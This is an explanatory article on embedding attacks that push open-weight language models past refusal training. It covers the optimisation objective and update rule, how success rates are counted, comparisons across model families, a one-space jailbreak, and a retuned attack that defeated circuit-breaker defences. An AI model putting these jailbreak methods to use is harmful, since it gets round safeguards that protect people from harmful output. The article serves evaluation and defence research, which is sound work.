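# Why embedding attacks on language models succeed on some models and fail on others, and how to compare jailbreak methods fairly

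## What an embedding attack is and how its success is counted

An embedding attack makes a language model answer a request that its developer trained it to refuse. It works on open-weight models, such as Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma, whose developers publish the trained parameters (the weights). The attacker leaves the weights unchanged and gradually adjusts the numbers that the model receives as input until the model begins its reply as a compliant assistant would. Researchers have published success rates for such attacks since 2023, and the rates differ widely between model families and sometimes between two papers on the same model. Explaining these differences requires knowing exactly what the attack does and what a published success rate measures.

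### From text to vectors

Before a language model processes text, a tokenizer splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model's first layer replaces each token with its embedding vector, a list of numbers learned during training, and every later layer works on vectors. The model then assigns each token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

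People who use a model through a website or an API can choose only tokens, so they can supply only the vectors that belong to tokens in the model's vocabulary. Someone who runs the model on their own machine can bypass the tokenizer and feed in any vector of the right length, including one that matches no token. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* (Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues, 2023) drew attention to this as a separate threat, because most earlier research had looked at attacks that an outsider could type into a commercial chatbot.

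The attack works against refusal training, in which developers train a chat model to decline harmful requests. Easley and Farquhar (2026), in *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment*, suspect that this training often barely changes the model's internal representation of a harmful request, and diverts it towards a refusal only late in the processing. They support this with what they call a loose check, in which a standard refusal-training method barely moved these representations. If they are right, the ability to answer is still in the weights, and the attacker has to find an input that brings it out.

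Gradient descent is the usual tool for that kind of search. It uses a loss, a number that is high when the outcome is far from the desired one. The gradient describes how the loss would respond to a small change in each adjustable quantity. Each quantity moves a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and the process repeats. Developers train a model's weights this way. An embedding attack keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the input vectors by the same procedure. Gradient descent can't be applied directly to tokens because there is no small step from one word to the next. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (2024) points out that finding the best string of tokens to append to a prompt is a combinatorial problem with exponentially many candidates.

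### The objective and the update rule

Later benchmarks took their embedding attack from *Soft Prompt Threats* (Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues, 2024). The attacker first writes a target string, which consists of an affirmative opening such as "Sure, here is" and a restatement of the request, but none of the harmful answer. The attack relies on the model continuing to comply once it has begun an affirmative reply, which the 2023 paper says models usually do.

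The loss is the cross-entropy between the model's output and the target. Written out for a target of $m$ tokens $y_1, \dots, y_m$, and leaving aside a constant factor, it is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{k=1}^{m} \log p\left(y_k \mid e^i, e_{adv}, y_1, \dots, y_{k-1}\right)$$

Here $e^i$ is the embedding vectors of the $i$-th request, $e_{adv}$ is the vectors the attacker controls, and $p$ is the probability the model assigns to the next target token given the request, the attack vectors and the earlier part of the target. The loss would be zero if the model gave every target token a probability of 1. A model well trained to refuse might give the opening "Sure" a probability of 1%, and that token alone would add about 4.6 to the loss.

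At each step $t$ the attacker first computes $G_t$, the gradient of the loss with respect to the attack vectors as they then stand:

$$G_t = \nabla_{e_{adv}} \mathcal{L}(F(e^i \,\|\, e_{adv}^{t}), y)$$

$F$ is the model, the double bar means that the attack vectors follow the request's own vectors, $y$ is the target, and $\nabla$ is the symbol for a gradient. The attacker then changes the vectors by the rule

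$$e_{adv}^{t+1} = e_{adv}^{t} - \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}(G_t)$$

The sign function keeps only the sign of each entry of the gradient, so every number in every attack vector moves by exactly the step size, $\alpha$, however steep the loss is. Schwinn and colleagues tried five optimisation methods and found this one the most stable. They kept $\alpha$ at 0.001 in all experiments, which affects models differently because their embeddings differ in scale.

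The 2024 set-up uses 1, 5 or 20 attack vectors, which start as the embeddings of a row of exclamation marks. The attacker places them after the request and leaves the request's own vectors unchanged, because altering those risks overfitting to the target and degrading the text that follows. There is no limit on how far the attack vectors can move.

An attacker can optimise for a single request or for many. In an individual attack each request gets its own perturbation, found by minimising the loss for that request alone. In a universal attack one perturbation $e_{adv}$ has to serve $N$ requests, and the attacker minimises the average:

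$$\min_{e_{adv}} \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathcal{L}\left(F\left(e^i \,\|\, e_{adv}\right), y\right)$$

(The target still restates each request, so strictly $y$ varies with $i$.) Universal attacks and attacks tuned to one request support different conclusions. Vectors tuned to one request have so much freedom that they may force a particular output the model could not otherwise have produced. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) used only universal attacks so that any success would show an ability of the model rather than an answer the attack had supplied.

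### What "the same attack" means on another model

An embedding perturbation is a set of coordinates in one model's embedding space. Because each model has its own space, the perturbation cannot be transferred directly to another model, whereas a text jailbreak is a string that anyone can paste into any of them. Schwinn and colleagues noted this limit in 2023, and research on harmless uses of learned input vectors has since measured how poorly such vectors transfer between models.

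*Can discrete information extraction prompts generalize across language models?* (2023) gives the clearest figures on how well optimised vectors transfer between models. The vectors were optimised to help seven small language models, including BERT and GPT-2, recall facts. All seven used embeddings of 768 numbers, so vectors from one could be inserted into another. Accuracy was 41 to 48% on the model the vectors were optimised for, but less than 5% on an unrelated model. It was 12 to 41% when one model was a compressed copy of the other, probably because the copy had begun its training with the original's embeddings. Vectors can't be moved directly between models whose embeddings differ in length, and *On Transferability of Prompt Tuning for Natural Language Processing* (2021) describes training a separate network to translate from one embedding space to the other.

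Vectors may transfer slightly better between closely related models. In *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026), vectors that improved object detection on Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that handles images and text, were tested unchanged on the newer Qwen3.5-9B. They closed about 17% of the gap between the newer model's unaided score and the score on the original model, and they made results worse on 7 of the 20 datasets. None of these experiments concerned refusals, but the obstacle to reusing vectors across models is not specific to the tasks tested.

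When a paper reports "the same attack" on Llama and on Mistral, the researchers have run the same procedure afresh on each model. They may copy the settings (step size, number of steps, number of vectors) from one model to the next, as Schwinn and colleagues did with their step size, or search for the best settings on each. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 21 open-weight models, searched for the best settings, with 40 trials for every pairing of attack and model. Copied settings test each model against only one fixed recipe, so tuned settings come closer to measuring how a model fares against a determined attacker.

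### Who runs such attacks, and why evaluators do

Anyone who has the model's weights and a suitable computer, which according to the 2024 paper can be consumer hardware, can run an embedding attack. An attacker can't send the resulting vectors to a closed model through an interface that accepts only text.

Safety evaluators nevertheless use the attack to test models in general. Che and colleagues point out that tests with text prompts give only a lower bound on a model's worst behaviour. No search of the possible prompts is complete, since there are more strings of just 20 tokens than particles in the known universe. Che and colleagues borrow a principle from engineering, which is to test a structure under heavier loads than it should meet in use.

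Every token's vector is itself a permissible attack vector, so an attacker who can append 20 free vectors could choose those of any 20-token string. The lowest loss attainable with free vectors therefore can't be higher than the lowest attainable with text of the same length. For this reason, Easley and Farquhar use their own embedding attack, optimised for each request, as an upper bound on what an attacker could do. They can also weaken it deliberately by letting the attacker alter as little as 1/32 of each vector.

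The bound, however, applies to the best vectors that exist, and gradient descent may not find them. If the optimiser gets stuck, a vulnerable model can look safe, and the measured success rate is only another lower bound on its vulnerability. Che and colleagues provide some evidence that the probe is informative in practice. In their experiments on 65 models trained to lose hazardous biology knowledge, the success of embedding attacks correlated with that of text attacks. But an open-weight model also faces stronger attacks, such as fine-tuning, in which the attacker retrains the weights. Hossain and colleagues found that on models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, the embedding attack raised harmfulness only mildly compared with fine-tuning. Embedding attacks can fairly be called "near-worst-case" among attacks on the input, provided that the optimiser finds vectors close to the best.

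### Counting successes

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of test requests for which a judge decides that the attack produced a harmful answer. The judge may be a list of refusal phrases, a trained classifier or another language model. The ASR should be reported with the no-attack rate, which is the share of the same requests that the model answers harmfully without an attack, according to the same judge. A model with an ASR of 90% and a no-attack rate of 80% had little resistance to begin with.

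Models differ in how they score even before any tampering. Hossain and colleagues measured this with StrongREJECT, which grades answers from 0 to 1 for compliance, specificity and persuasiveness. The chat version of Mistral-7B scored 0.64, and the base version, which has not been trained to act as an assistant, scored 0.31. After reading the base model's outputs, they attributed the difference to poor instruction-following, so the lower score probably doesn't mean that the base model is more cautious.

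Even with the requests and the judge held fixed, there are several ways to count, because an attack produces a whole series of perturbations. In the 2024 study an attack on harmful requests ran for 200 steps, and Schwinn and colleagues read the model's output at every tenth step. They report three quantities:

- First-response success (FAR in the paper) looks at the first response in which the target string appears. They use it for individual attacks.
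- Cumulative success (CU) counts a request if the judge labels any of the sampled responses harmful. With $R_i$ for the set of responses to request $i$, it is $\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \delta_i$, where $\delta_i$ is 1 if $R_i$ contains at least one such response and 0 otherwise.
- Last-step success (LA) looks only at the final perturbation. They use it for universal attacks.

Suppose the target first appears at step 30, but the rest of that reply is nonsense. Step 80 produces a harmful answer, and by step 200 the model is refusing again. A careful judge would record a success on the cumulative count and a failure on the other two. The choice of count can greatly change the reported success rate. For individual attacks with 20 vectors on Llama 2, first-response success was 68.5% and cumulative success was 100%.

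### What a success rate is made of

For an embedding attack to be counted as a success, the optimiser has to get the model to produce the target string, a harmful answer has to follow that string, and the judge has to label the answer correctly. A model can do well or badly at any of these steps for reasons unrelated to the other two.

Let $r$ be the share of requests on which the optimiser reaches the target, $h$ the share of those on which a harmful answer follows, and $g$ the share of the remaining requests that the model answers harmfully anyway. The true share of harmful answers is then $T = rh + (1-r)g$. The judge catches a fraction $s$ of the harmful answers and wrongly flags a fraction $f$ of the harmless ones, so that

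$$\text{ASR} = sT + f(1-T)$$

This holds for one response per request. Under cumulative counting each sampled response gets its own chance, and a single positive label is enough.

Papers do not always distinguish these terms. In 2023 Schwinn and colleagues reported an $r$ of 100% on Llama 2, with the attack triggering the target after fewer than nine passes through the model on average. The same paper mentions that in some cases the model then repeated one phrase over and over, which lowers $h$. The 2024 paper's appendix describes the judged text as 100 tokens generated after the request, the attack vectors and the target. If the evaluators supplied the target, a response could count as harmful at a step where the model would not have produced the target on its own. The judge in that study looked for refusal phrases. The paper acknowledges that this method can count a harmful answer as harmless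 because it contains an apology, or count gibberish as harmful because it doesn't.

An invented example shows how much a single percentage can hide. Two models each face the same 100 requests.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Optimiser reaches the target | 60 | 100 |
| Harmful answer follows | 54 | 30 |
| Harmful answers the judge flags | 54 | 30 |
| Harmless answers the judge flags | 0 | 24 |
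| Measured ASR | 54% | 54% |

On Model A, the optimiser fails to produce the target opening for 40 requests, and the model refuses all of them. When the target does appear, the model nearly always goes on to give a harmful answer, so a better-tuned attack might raise its score to 90%. On Model B, the optimiser always produces the target, but the model mostly rambles afterwards, and the judge wrongly counts about a third of the rambling as compliance. More optimisation would not raise Model B's $r$ any further, but a better judge would cut its measured rate to 30%.

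## One attack on several model families

In a 2024 preprint, Schwinn and colleagues ran the same embedding attack on four models. They kept the requests, step size, number of steps and judge the same, so that only the model changed. Success rates differed between models, but which model looked hardest to attack depended on how they counted a success and how many vectors the attack could adjust.

### Four models, four rankings

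The 520 harmful requests come from AdvBench, which Zou and colleagues published in 2023 to measure how often models comply. The judge was the list of refusal phrases already mentioned, which includes "Sorry" and "I can't assist". Each request accounts for about 0.2 percentage points.

All four models have about 7 billion parameters:

- Llama 2 is the chat version of Meta's model, which Meta trained to refuse harmful requests.
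- Vicuna (version 1.5) is a chat model whose makers fine-tuned it on conversations that ChatGPT users had shared online.
- LlamaGuard is a safety classifier from Meta. It labels requests and responses as safe or unsafe, and Meta didn't build it to answer anything.
- Mistral is Mistral-7B-v0.1, a base model. Mistral AI released a separate version for chat.

The table gives success rates in percent for attacks with 20 vectors, tested on the same requests that the attack had trained on.

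| Attack and measure | Llama 2 | LlamaGuard | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual, first-response | 68.5 | 95.8 | 98.1 | 93.3 |
| Individual, cumulative | 100 | 100 | 99.4 | 97.9 |
| Universal, last-step | 95.6 | 97.1 | 97.7 | 71.2 |
| Universal, cumulative | 98.3 | 98.5 | 97.7 | 97.7 |

For individual attacks, Llama 2 has by far the lowest first-response success rate, almost 25 points below Vicuna. With cumulative counting, the same attacks succeed on all 520 requests for Llama 2, and Vicuna has the lowest rate. For universal attacks, Vicuna also has the lowest last-step rate, 24 points below Llama 2. With cumulative counting, Vicuna and Mistral tie for the lowest universal-attack rate, and all four models are within one point of each other.

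Llama 2's jump from 68.5% to 100% is probably due to late refusals. The first reply to contain the target string often still contained a refusal phrase. Either a perturbation sampled later in the run avoided the refusal, or the judge wrongly counted one as a success.

Vicuna's last-step rate was low for a different reason. The optimiser evidently found vectors that worked on nearly every request and then moved away from them. Going from 5 vectors to 20 lowered the universal attack's last-step rate from 87.1% to 71.2%, but the cumulative rate barely changed, from 97.9% to 97.7%. Schwinn and colleagues found that perturbations from the final step did worse than earlier ones in every setting they tried, but they reported the final step anyway for simplicity. Using more vectors also hurt in a separate experiment, in which they tried to recover facts about Harry Potter from a model fine-tuned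 to forget them. They attributed that result to overfitting to the target string.

The number of vectors also changes the ranking. With one vector, Llama 2 had the lowest rate on three of the four measures, including universal last-step success (79.4%, against 85.4% for Vicuna). Extra vectors helped the attack on Llama 2 but made little difference to individual attacks on Vicuna. First-response success on Llama 2 rose from 53.8% with one vector to 68.5% with 20, while on Vicuna it stayed between 93.3% and 93.7%.

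If the 520 requests are treated as a random sample, the standard error on Llama 2's 68.5% is about 2 points, so the choice of requests can't explain a 25-point gap. The last-step figures are much less stable. Schwinn and colleagues also optimised universal attacks on a half or a quarter of the requests and tested them on the rest. The table below gives last-step success in percent for the two models that could rank last.

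| Share of requests used for optimisation | Llama 2: 1, 5, 20 vectors | Vicuna: 1, 5, 20 vectors |
|---|---|---|
| All (tested on the same requests) | 79.4, 88.5, 95.6 | 85.4, 87.1, 71.2 |
| Half | 90.8, 67.3, 79.6 | 93.8, 92.7, 83.8 |
| A quarter | 89.7, 89.0, 66.9 | 83.8, 85.9, 85.1 |

Llama 2 is harder to attack in five of the nine settings and Vicuna in four. With 5 vectors, the attack's success rate on Llama 2 falls by 21 points when the attacker trains on half of the requests, then recovers completely when the attacker trains on a quarter. The arbitrary point at which the run stopped is a more likely cause of this pattern than any property of Llama 2. In a comparison with fine-tuning, a universal attack on Llama 2 that also trained on a quarter of the requests had reached 93.6% after 90 steps, which is higher than any of the three last-step figures for that split.

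### A discrepancy, and twelve stubborn requests

The preprint is inconsistent about cumulative success rates. According to its text, individual attacks reach 100% on every model except Vicuna, but in its results table Llama 2 reaches 89.4% with one vector, 96.7% with 5 and 100% with 20. The table is more reliable because, also according to the text, Llama 2's cumulative rate increases with the number of vectors, which would be impossible if it started at 100%.

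Schwinn and colleagues later published a version at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, but it doesn't settle the matter because they had changed the experiment. They took the requests from a newer set, HarmBench, and used its accompanying classifier as the judge. They also removed LlamaGuard from the list of models and added Llama 3 and two models with an extra defence. The embedding attack has a cumulative success rate of 100% on all five models in the main chart.

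The embedding attack reached 100% on every model, so its success rate can't rank them. Three of the four text-based attacks in the same chart succeeded on at least 65.5% of requests on Vicuna and at most 34.5% on Llama 2, while the fourth reached 100% on both. The two models therefore differ in how they respond to attacks, but an embedding attack with 200 steps and 20 chances to succeed is too strong to show the difference.

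The small differences near 100% in the preprint may come from its keyword-based judge. Mistral's rate was 97.7% in every universal setting where the attack trained and tested on the full set, which leaves 12 of the 520 requests unsuccessful. The preprint also lists 12 requests that never succeeded on Mistral. Eleven concern illegal drugs and one concerns evading taxes "legally", so each contains "illegal" or "legally". Schwinn and colleagues took their keyword method from Zou and colleagues. Both words are on a refusal list that Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2025) reprint in *Circumventing Safety Alignment in Large Language Models Through Embedding Space Toxicity Attenuation* and trace to the same source.

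If the 2024 study used the same list, a fully compliant answer that repeated the wording of the request would have counted as a refusal. That seems a likelier explanation than a base model being especially cautious about drugs. It may not be the whole explanation, since at least one other request in AdvBench contains "illegally" and isn't among the 12. Vicuna's cumulative rates for universal attacks level off close to Mistral's, so its last place on that measure is weak evidence that it resists attacks.

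### What the models do without an attack

The preprint's tables of success rates have no column for unattacked models, and for two of the four models this is a serious gap.

Mistral-7B-v0.1 is a base model, so it continues text and has no particular tendency to refuse. Given a harmful request, it might answer, add more requests of the same kind, or wander off. The keyword judge would count all of these outputs as harmful because none contains a refusal phrase such as an apology. LlamaGuard's correct verdict on a harmful request, "unsafe", contains no refusal phrase either, so the judge would record a correct classification as a successful attack. Whether this happened depends on how the experiment presented the requests to LlamaGuard. But Meta didn't build LlamaGuard to converse, so its 95.8% rate can't be interpreted as a failure of refusal training.

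The preprint does compare the toxicity of responses from attacked and unattacked models. Schwinn and colleagues scored each response from 0 to 1 with the classifier toxic-bert and tested whether scores tended to be higher under attack. The evidence for higher scores was very strong for Llama 2 ($p \approx 6 \times 10^{-34}$), strong for LlamaGuard ($p \approx 6 \times 10^{-7}$), and weaker for Mistral ($p \approx 0.007$). There was no detectable difference for Vicuna ($p \approx 0.73$).

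The Vicuna result may mean that the model answered harmful requests just as readily without the attack, or that toxic-bert missed the change. Schwinn and colleagues warn that toxic-bert detects explicit language but often misses subtler harm. Instructions for fraud, for example, can be harmful without containing any explicit language.

Results in *Single Character Perturbations Break LLM Alignment* (Lin, Brown and colleagues, 2025) favour the second reading. Lin and colleagues gave 100 AdvBench requests to 14 open models with 6 to 72 billion parameters, and also judged the answers with a list of refusal phrases. Without any attack, the 7-billion-parameter Vicuna answered only 3 of the 100 requests, so the embedding attack's high success rates on Vicuna probably do reflect a large change in behaviour. Subtracting 3 points from the 2024 figures would still be wrong, because Lin and colleagues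 used each model's default chat template, and a different format could produce a different no-attack rate.

Across the 14 models Lin and colleagues tested, no-attack rates ranged from 0% to 73%. They then added a single space to the end of the template, where the model begins its reply. This required no optimisation. They had discovered the effect through an error in another experiment. The table shows ten of the models.

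| Model | No-attack rate (%) | With a space added (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon 7B | 73 | 84 |
| Guanaco 7B | 36 | 100 |
| Mistral 7B | 21 | 58 |
| MPT 7B | 15 | 21 |
| Vicuna 7B | 3 | 100 |
| Vicuna 13B | 1 | 72 |
| Llama 7B (first version) | 1 | 92 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0 | 3 |
| Qwen2 72B | 0 | 37 |

The added space raised the rate by 11 points on Falcon and 71 on the larger Vicuna. Falcon's figure in the right-hand column is still higher, 84% against 72%, because Falcon answered most harmful requests even without the space, so that column alone doesn't show how vulnerable each model was to the space. The Mistral row can't supply what is missing from the 2024 study, because Lin and colleagues tested chat models and the 2024 study attacked the base model.

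Two authors checked the judge by hand and agreed with it on 74 of 80 outputs, an error rate of 7.5%. Errors of that size could matter for MPT, whose result changed by 6 points, but not for Vicuna. The table also shows that size matters within a family, since the space worked on every request for the smaller Vicuna model and on 72% for the larger one. A result for one Vicuna model therefore may not hold for another.

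### Later runs on other models

Two later papers ran embedding attacks on a partly different set of models, and they disagree about Llama 2.

In *SOS! Soft Prompt Attack Against Open-Source Large Language Models* (2024), Yang, Backes and colleagues optimised a single vector on 10 harmful requests and tested it as a universal attack on 100 unseen ones. They counted an attack as successful if the model didn't refuse and gave a reasonable answer, and they checked a random subset of the successes by reading them. They also ran GCG (greedy coordinate gradient), the best-known attack that uses gradients to search for a string of real tokens.

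| Model | Embedding attack, of 100 | GCG, of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 96 | 51 |
| Vicuna 13B | 95 | 48 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 82 | 30 |
| Llama 2 7B | 60 | 21 |

The Mistral model here is the chat version, and it is harder to attack than either Vicuna model. In the 2024 preprint, the base version of Mistral looked slightly easier to attack than Vicuna, judging by first-response success. The set-up may explain part of the difference, but the two Mistral models should have separate rows in any comparison.

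Llama 2 was the hardest of the four models for both attacks. But when Yang and colleagues let the attack adjust more vectors, its success on Llama 2 rose from 60 to 88 of 100, so most of the model's apparent resistance was specific to the one-vector attack. This agrees with the 2024 preprint, where extra vectors also helped individual attacks most on Llama 2.

Zhang and colleagues used the embedding attack as a baseline for their own method. They ran it on all 520 AdvBench requests and five chat models: Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen2.5 7B, Vicuna 13B and Gemma 2 9B. They raised the limit to 300 steps and let the attack stop early. GPT-4o graded each response from 1 to 10, and only a 10 counted as a success.

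The embedding attack's success rate ranged from 41.92% to 89.23% across five models. The highest rate appears to belong to Llama 2 in the paper's bar chart, which prints figures only for the two best methods on each model. If so, Llama 2 was the easiest of the five to attack, ahead of the 13-billion-parameter Vicuna. Yang and colleagues had found the reverse for the same two models, with a success rate 35 points higher on Vicuna.

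Both results can be right. Yang and colleagues tested one vector on unseen requests, while Zhang and colleagues used the embedding attack's published code with a longer run and a stricter judge. Llama 2 may resist weak attacks well but strong ones poorly. Successful attacks on Llama 2 may also produce answers detailed enough to score a 10, while other models may produce the affirmative opening and then little of use.

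Zhang and colleagues describe several ways the attack failed after the target string had appeared. Some replies collapsed into endless repetition. Others drifted to a harmless subject, and one reply to a request for a weapon became a tutorial for a plush toy. In other cases, the model gave the affirmative opening and then refused, once continuing with "Just kidding!" and a recommendation to study ethical hacking. They report that Qwen2.5 often added disclaimers of this kind, and they expect such failures especially in models with a strong grasp of meaning, such as Qwen2.5 and Llama 3. More optimisation would gain the attacker little, as with the invented Model B.

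The range of 41.92% to 89.23% can't be attributed to model family alone, because the five models also differ in size, from 3 to 13 billion parameters.

### Does safety training explain the differences?

Yang and colleagues think Llama 2 and Mistral did better than Vicuna because their developers trained them more thoroughly for safety. There is some good evidence for this, at least for Llama 2.

Llama 2's chat version, Vicuna 1.5 and LlamaGuard all began as the same pretrained Llama 2 model. Because they share its architecture, tokenizer and pretraining, the difference in first-response success between Llama 2's chat version (68.5%) and Vicuna (93.3%) must come from later training. Meta trained its chat model specifically to refuse, while Vicuna was trained on shared ChatGPT conversations and could learn to refuse only from the refusals they contained.

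Yang and colleagues also ran an experiment that works as a control, though they didn't present it as one. They optimised vectors to make the same four models answer ordinary questions in the style of a pirate, with 10 training examples and 100 test questions from each of two collections. GPT-3.5 judged the style. The attack succeeded on 98 and 99 of the 100 questions for Llama 2, and 98 and 97 for the smaller Vicuna. Llama 2 is evidently no harder to steer this way when the goal is harmless. The 36-point gap appeared only for harmful requests, as one would expect if refusal training caused it.

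The pirate attack, used as a control, succeeded on 84 and 93 questions with Mistral, the lowest figures of the four models on both collections. Some of Mistral's apparent safety may therefore come from a poor fit between the model and this optimiser. The comparison is imperfect, because the pirate attack trained on complete answers and the harmful one on affirmative openings, but it casts doubt on whether better safeguards explain Mistral's 82.

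Llama 2 is also harder than Vicuna to jailbreak with text attacks, though the success rates differ a great deal between two sources. The 2024 preprint cites GCG success rates of 56% on Llama 2 and 99% on Vicuna, while Yang and colleagues found 21 successes out of 100 on Llama 2 and 51 out of 100 on Vicuna.

Safety training explains the rest of the evidence less well. Llama 2 falls behind Vicuna in some or all of three cases: when the attack gets 20 vectors, when the measure changes to last-step success, and when another group reruns the attack. A model that was simply safer should stay ahead in all three. Meta's training seems to have made harmful answers harder to get from Llama 2 but not impossible, and a large enough attack budget removes the advantage.

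Developers can also make a model look safe by accident. Lin and colleagues investigated why adding a single space jailbroke Vicuna and Guanaco but had no effect on Llama 2, which uses the same tokenizer. In ordinary text, the tokenizer nearly always merges a space with the word after it, so a lone space token is rare and tends to come before numbers. Several models responded to the added space by starting a numbered list, and a model that starts listing steps has begun to comply with the request.

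Llama 2 behaved differently. It normally began every reply with a space. When the space had already been added, it went on to a word, much as it normally would, and its next-token predictions barely changed. The first Llama model also began every reply with a space, but it produced another one even after the added space, and its rate of harmful answers rose from 1% to 92%. Lin and colleagues concluded that some step in Llama 2's fine-tuning had taught it to handle the space, and that this protected it.

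Stable predictions don't fully explain why some models resist the attack. MPT's predictions changed about as drastically as Vicuna's when the space was added, yet its rate of harmful answers rose only from 15% to 21%. A disturbed first token can lead a model to comply, but whether it does depends on the model.

To test their explanation, Lin and colleagues fine-tuned Vicuna 7B twice on the same 1,000 examples from LIMA, a general collection of instructions and answers. In one run, they put a space in front of each example. When a space was then added to requests, the model trained without spaces gave harmful answers to 99% of them, and the model trained with spaces to 23%. Because both runs used the same examples, the 76-point difference came from formatting rather than from extra safety training. Adding other punctuation marks still produced harmful answers from the model trained with spaces.

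## A defence that looked robust until the attack was retuned

Formatting happened to protect Llama 2 from an added space. A deliberate defence can also look stronger than it is if the attack used to test it is poorly suited to the defended model. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) introduced a defence for language models and reported that embedding attacks rarely got past it. A month later, in July 2024, Schwinn (lead author of the embedding-attack papers of 2023 and 2024) and Geisler attacked the same two defended models with a modified embedding attack, which succeeded on every request.

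### How circuit breakers work

Refusal training can leave a model able to give harmful answers. The circuit breaker defence therefore trains the model so that harmful text no longer produces the internal representations needed to continue it. The model then usually trails off into meaningless text.

Zou and colleagues keep a frozen copy of the original model, $M$, and train a second copy, $cb$, by adding small sets of new weights to its layers. The training uses two collections of text. One contains harmful requests and answers ($x_s$), and the other contains ordinary conversations that the model should still handle well ($x_r$). Each collection has its own loss:

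$$\mathcal{L}_s = \operatorname{ReLU}\left(\cos\left(\text{rep}_{M}(x_s),\, \text{rep}_{cb}(x_s)\right)\right)$$

$$\mathcal{L}_r = \left\| \text{rep}_{M}(x_r) - \text{rep}_{cb}(x_r) \right\|_2$$

The cosine is 1 when two representations point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Minimising $\mathcal{L}_s$ turns the representations of harmful text away from their original direction. ReLU replaces negative values with zero, so turning them past a right angle does not reduce the loss further. $\mathcal{L}_r$ is the distance between the old and new representations of ordinary text, and minimising it preserves the model's normal behaviour.

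The total loss is $c_s\mathcal{L}_s + c_r\mathcal{L}_r$. At step $t$ of $T$, the weights are $c_s = \alpha(1 - t/2T)$ and $c_r = \alpha t/2T$, where $\alpha$ is a constant. Training therefore starts with only the disruption loss and ends with both losses weighted equally. It takes 150 steps, or about 20 minutes on one high-end graphics processor.

Circuit breakers mainly reduce $h$, the share of requests on which a harmful answer follows the target string. They may also reduce $r$, the share on which the optimiser reaches the target, because the target restates the harmful request. When Zou and colleagues started the model's reply with a harmful opening, the representations often began to change before the model had generated anything.

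### The original results

Zou and colleagues applied the defence to the chat versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. They took the requests from HarmBench, judged the replies with its classifier and checked the judgements by hand. The table gives success rates in percent for some of their attacks. In PAIR, a second language model keeps rewriting the request. In prefilling, the attacker writes the first words of the model's reply.

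| Attack | Mistral 7B | Mistral 7B, defended | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 8B, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8 | 4.9 | 12.4 | 1.2 |
| GCG | 88.7 | 11.2 | 44.5 | 2.5 |
| PAIR | 69.5 | 23.3 | 18.7 | 7.5 |
| Prefilling | 95.0 | 4.9 | 84.9 | 3.3 |
| Embedding attack | 92.1 | 15.7 | 80.4 | 9.6 |

The models' scores on a standard test of conversational ability hardly changed (7.60 to 7.53 for Mistral, 8.05 to 8.00 for Llama 3). The embedding attack was the most important test of the robustness claim, because Zou and colleagues treated attacks on embeddings and internal representations as proxies for the worst case.

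Zou and colleagues give the settings of their embedding attack in an appendix. The attack adjusted 20 vectors, which started as the embeddings of a row of x's, for up to 500 steps of plain gradient descent. The learning rate, which scales the size of each step, was 0.0001 for Mistral and 0.001 for Llama 3. The attack stopped early if the loss fell below 0.05 for Mistral or 0.01 for Llama 3, because further optimisation sometimes made the replies less coherent. The tenfold difference in learning rates suggests that one rate did not suit both models. But the appendix gives only one rate for each base model, so the defended and undefended versions were apparently attacked with the same one.

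### What the re-test changed

According to *Revisiting JBShield* (2026), a paper on a related type of defence, Schwinn and Geisler made only three changes to the original attack. They used a different optimiser, started the vectors from a different point and sampled several responses per request.

| Attack on the defended model | Mistral 7B (%) | Llama 3 8B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original attack | 15.7 | 9.6 |
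| New optimiser and starting point | 57.2 | 51.7 |
| The same, with several responses sampled | 100 | 100 |

The new optimiser and starting point together added about 42 points on each model, and sampling several responses added another 43 on Mistral and 48 on Llama 3. The better search therefore accounts for slightly less than half of the total rise. That share depends on the order of the changes, since sampling more responses might have added more to the original attack than to the improved one. The figures also don't separate the effect of the optimiser from that of the starting point.

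The first increase is strong evidence that the original evaluation underestimated how vulnerable the models were. The attacker still adjusted only the input and had one chance per request, but found better vectors that the original attack had missed.

The second increase is harder to interpret because it comes with a different definition of success. If each attempt succeeded independently with probability $p$, at least one of $K$ attempts would succeed with probability $1-(1-p)^K$. With 20 attempts, the number in the 2024 study, the original attack's success rates of 15.7% and 9.6% would rise to 97% and 87%. The real figures would be lower because some requests are harder than others, but repetition alone could have produced a large rise. More responses also give the judge more chances to mistake a circuit breaker's garbled output for a harmful answer.

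The 100% figures therefore can't be compared with the original results for undefended models. The original attack scored 80.4% on undefended Llama 3, so comparing that with 100% for the defended version would make circuit breakers appear to make the model easier to attack. Measuring the defence's effect fairly would require running the new optimiser on both versions with the same number of responses. Schwinn and Geisler's full attack also reached 100% on Llama 2, Vicuna and Mistral, the same maximum as in the 2024 study.

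### How a poor setting looks like robustness

Plain gradient descent moves each number by the learning rate times the gradient, so the right learning rate depends on how steeply the loss changes. Take a loss of $\frac{c}{2}x^2$, where $x$ is the distance from the best possible input and $c$ describes how sharply the loss curves. The gradient is $cx$. With learning rate $\eta$, each step multiplies the distance by $1-\eta c$, so after $n$ steps

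$$x_n = (1-\eta c)^n x_0$$

Suppose an evaluator attacks three invented models with a learning rate of 0.001 for 500 steps.

| Curvature $c$ | Result after 500 steps |
|---|---|
| 10 | Less than 1% of the distance remains |
| 0.1 | About 95% of the distance remains |
| 3,000 | The distance doubles at every step, and the search runs away |

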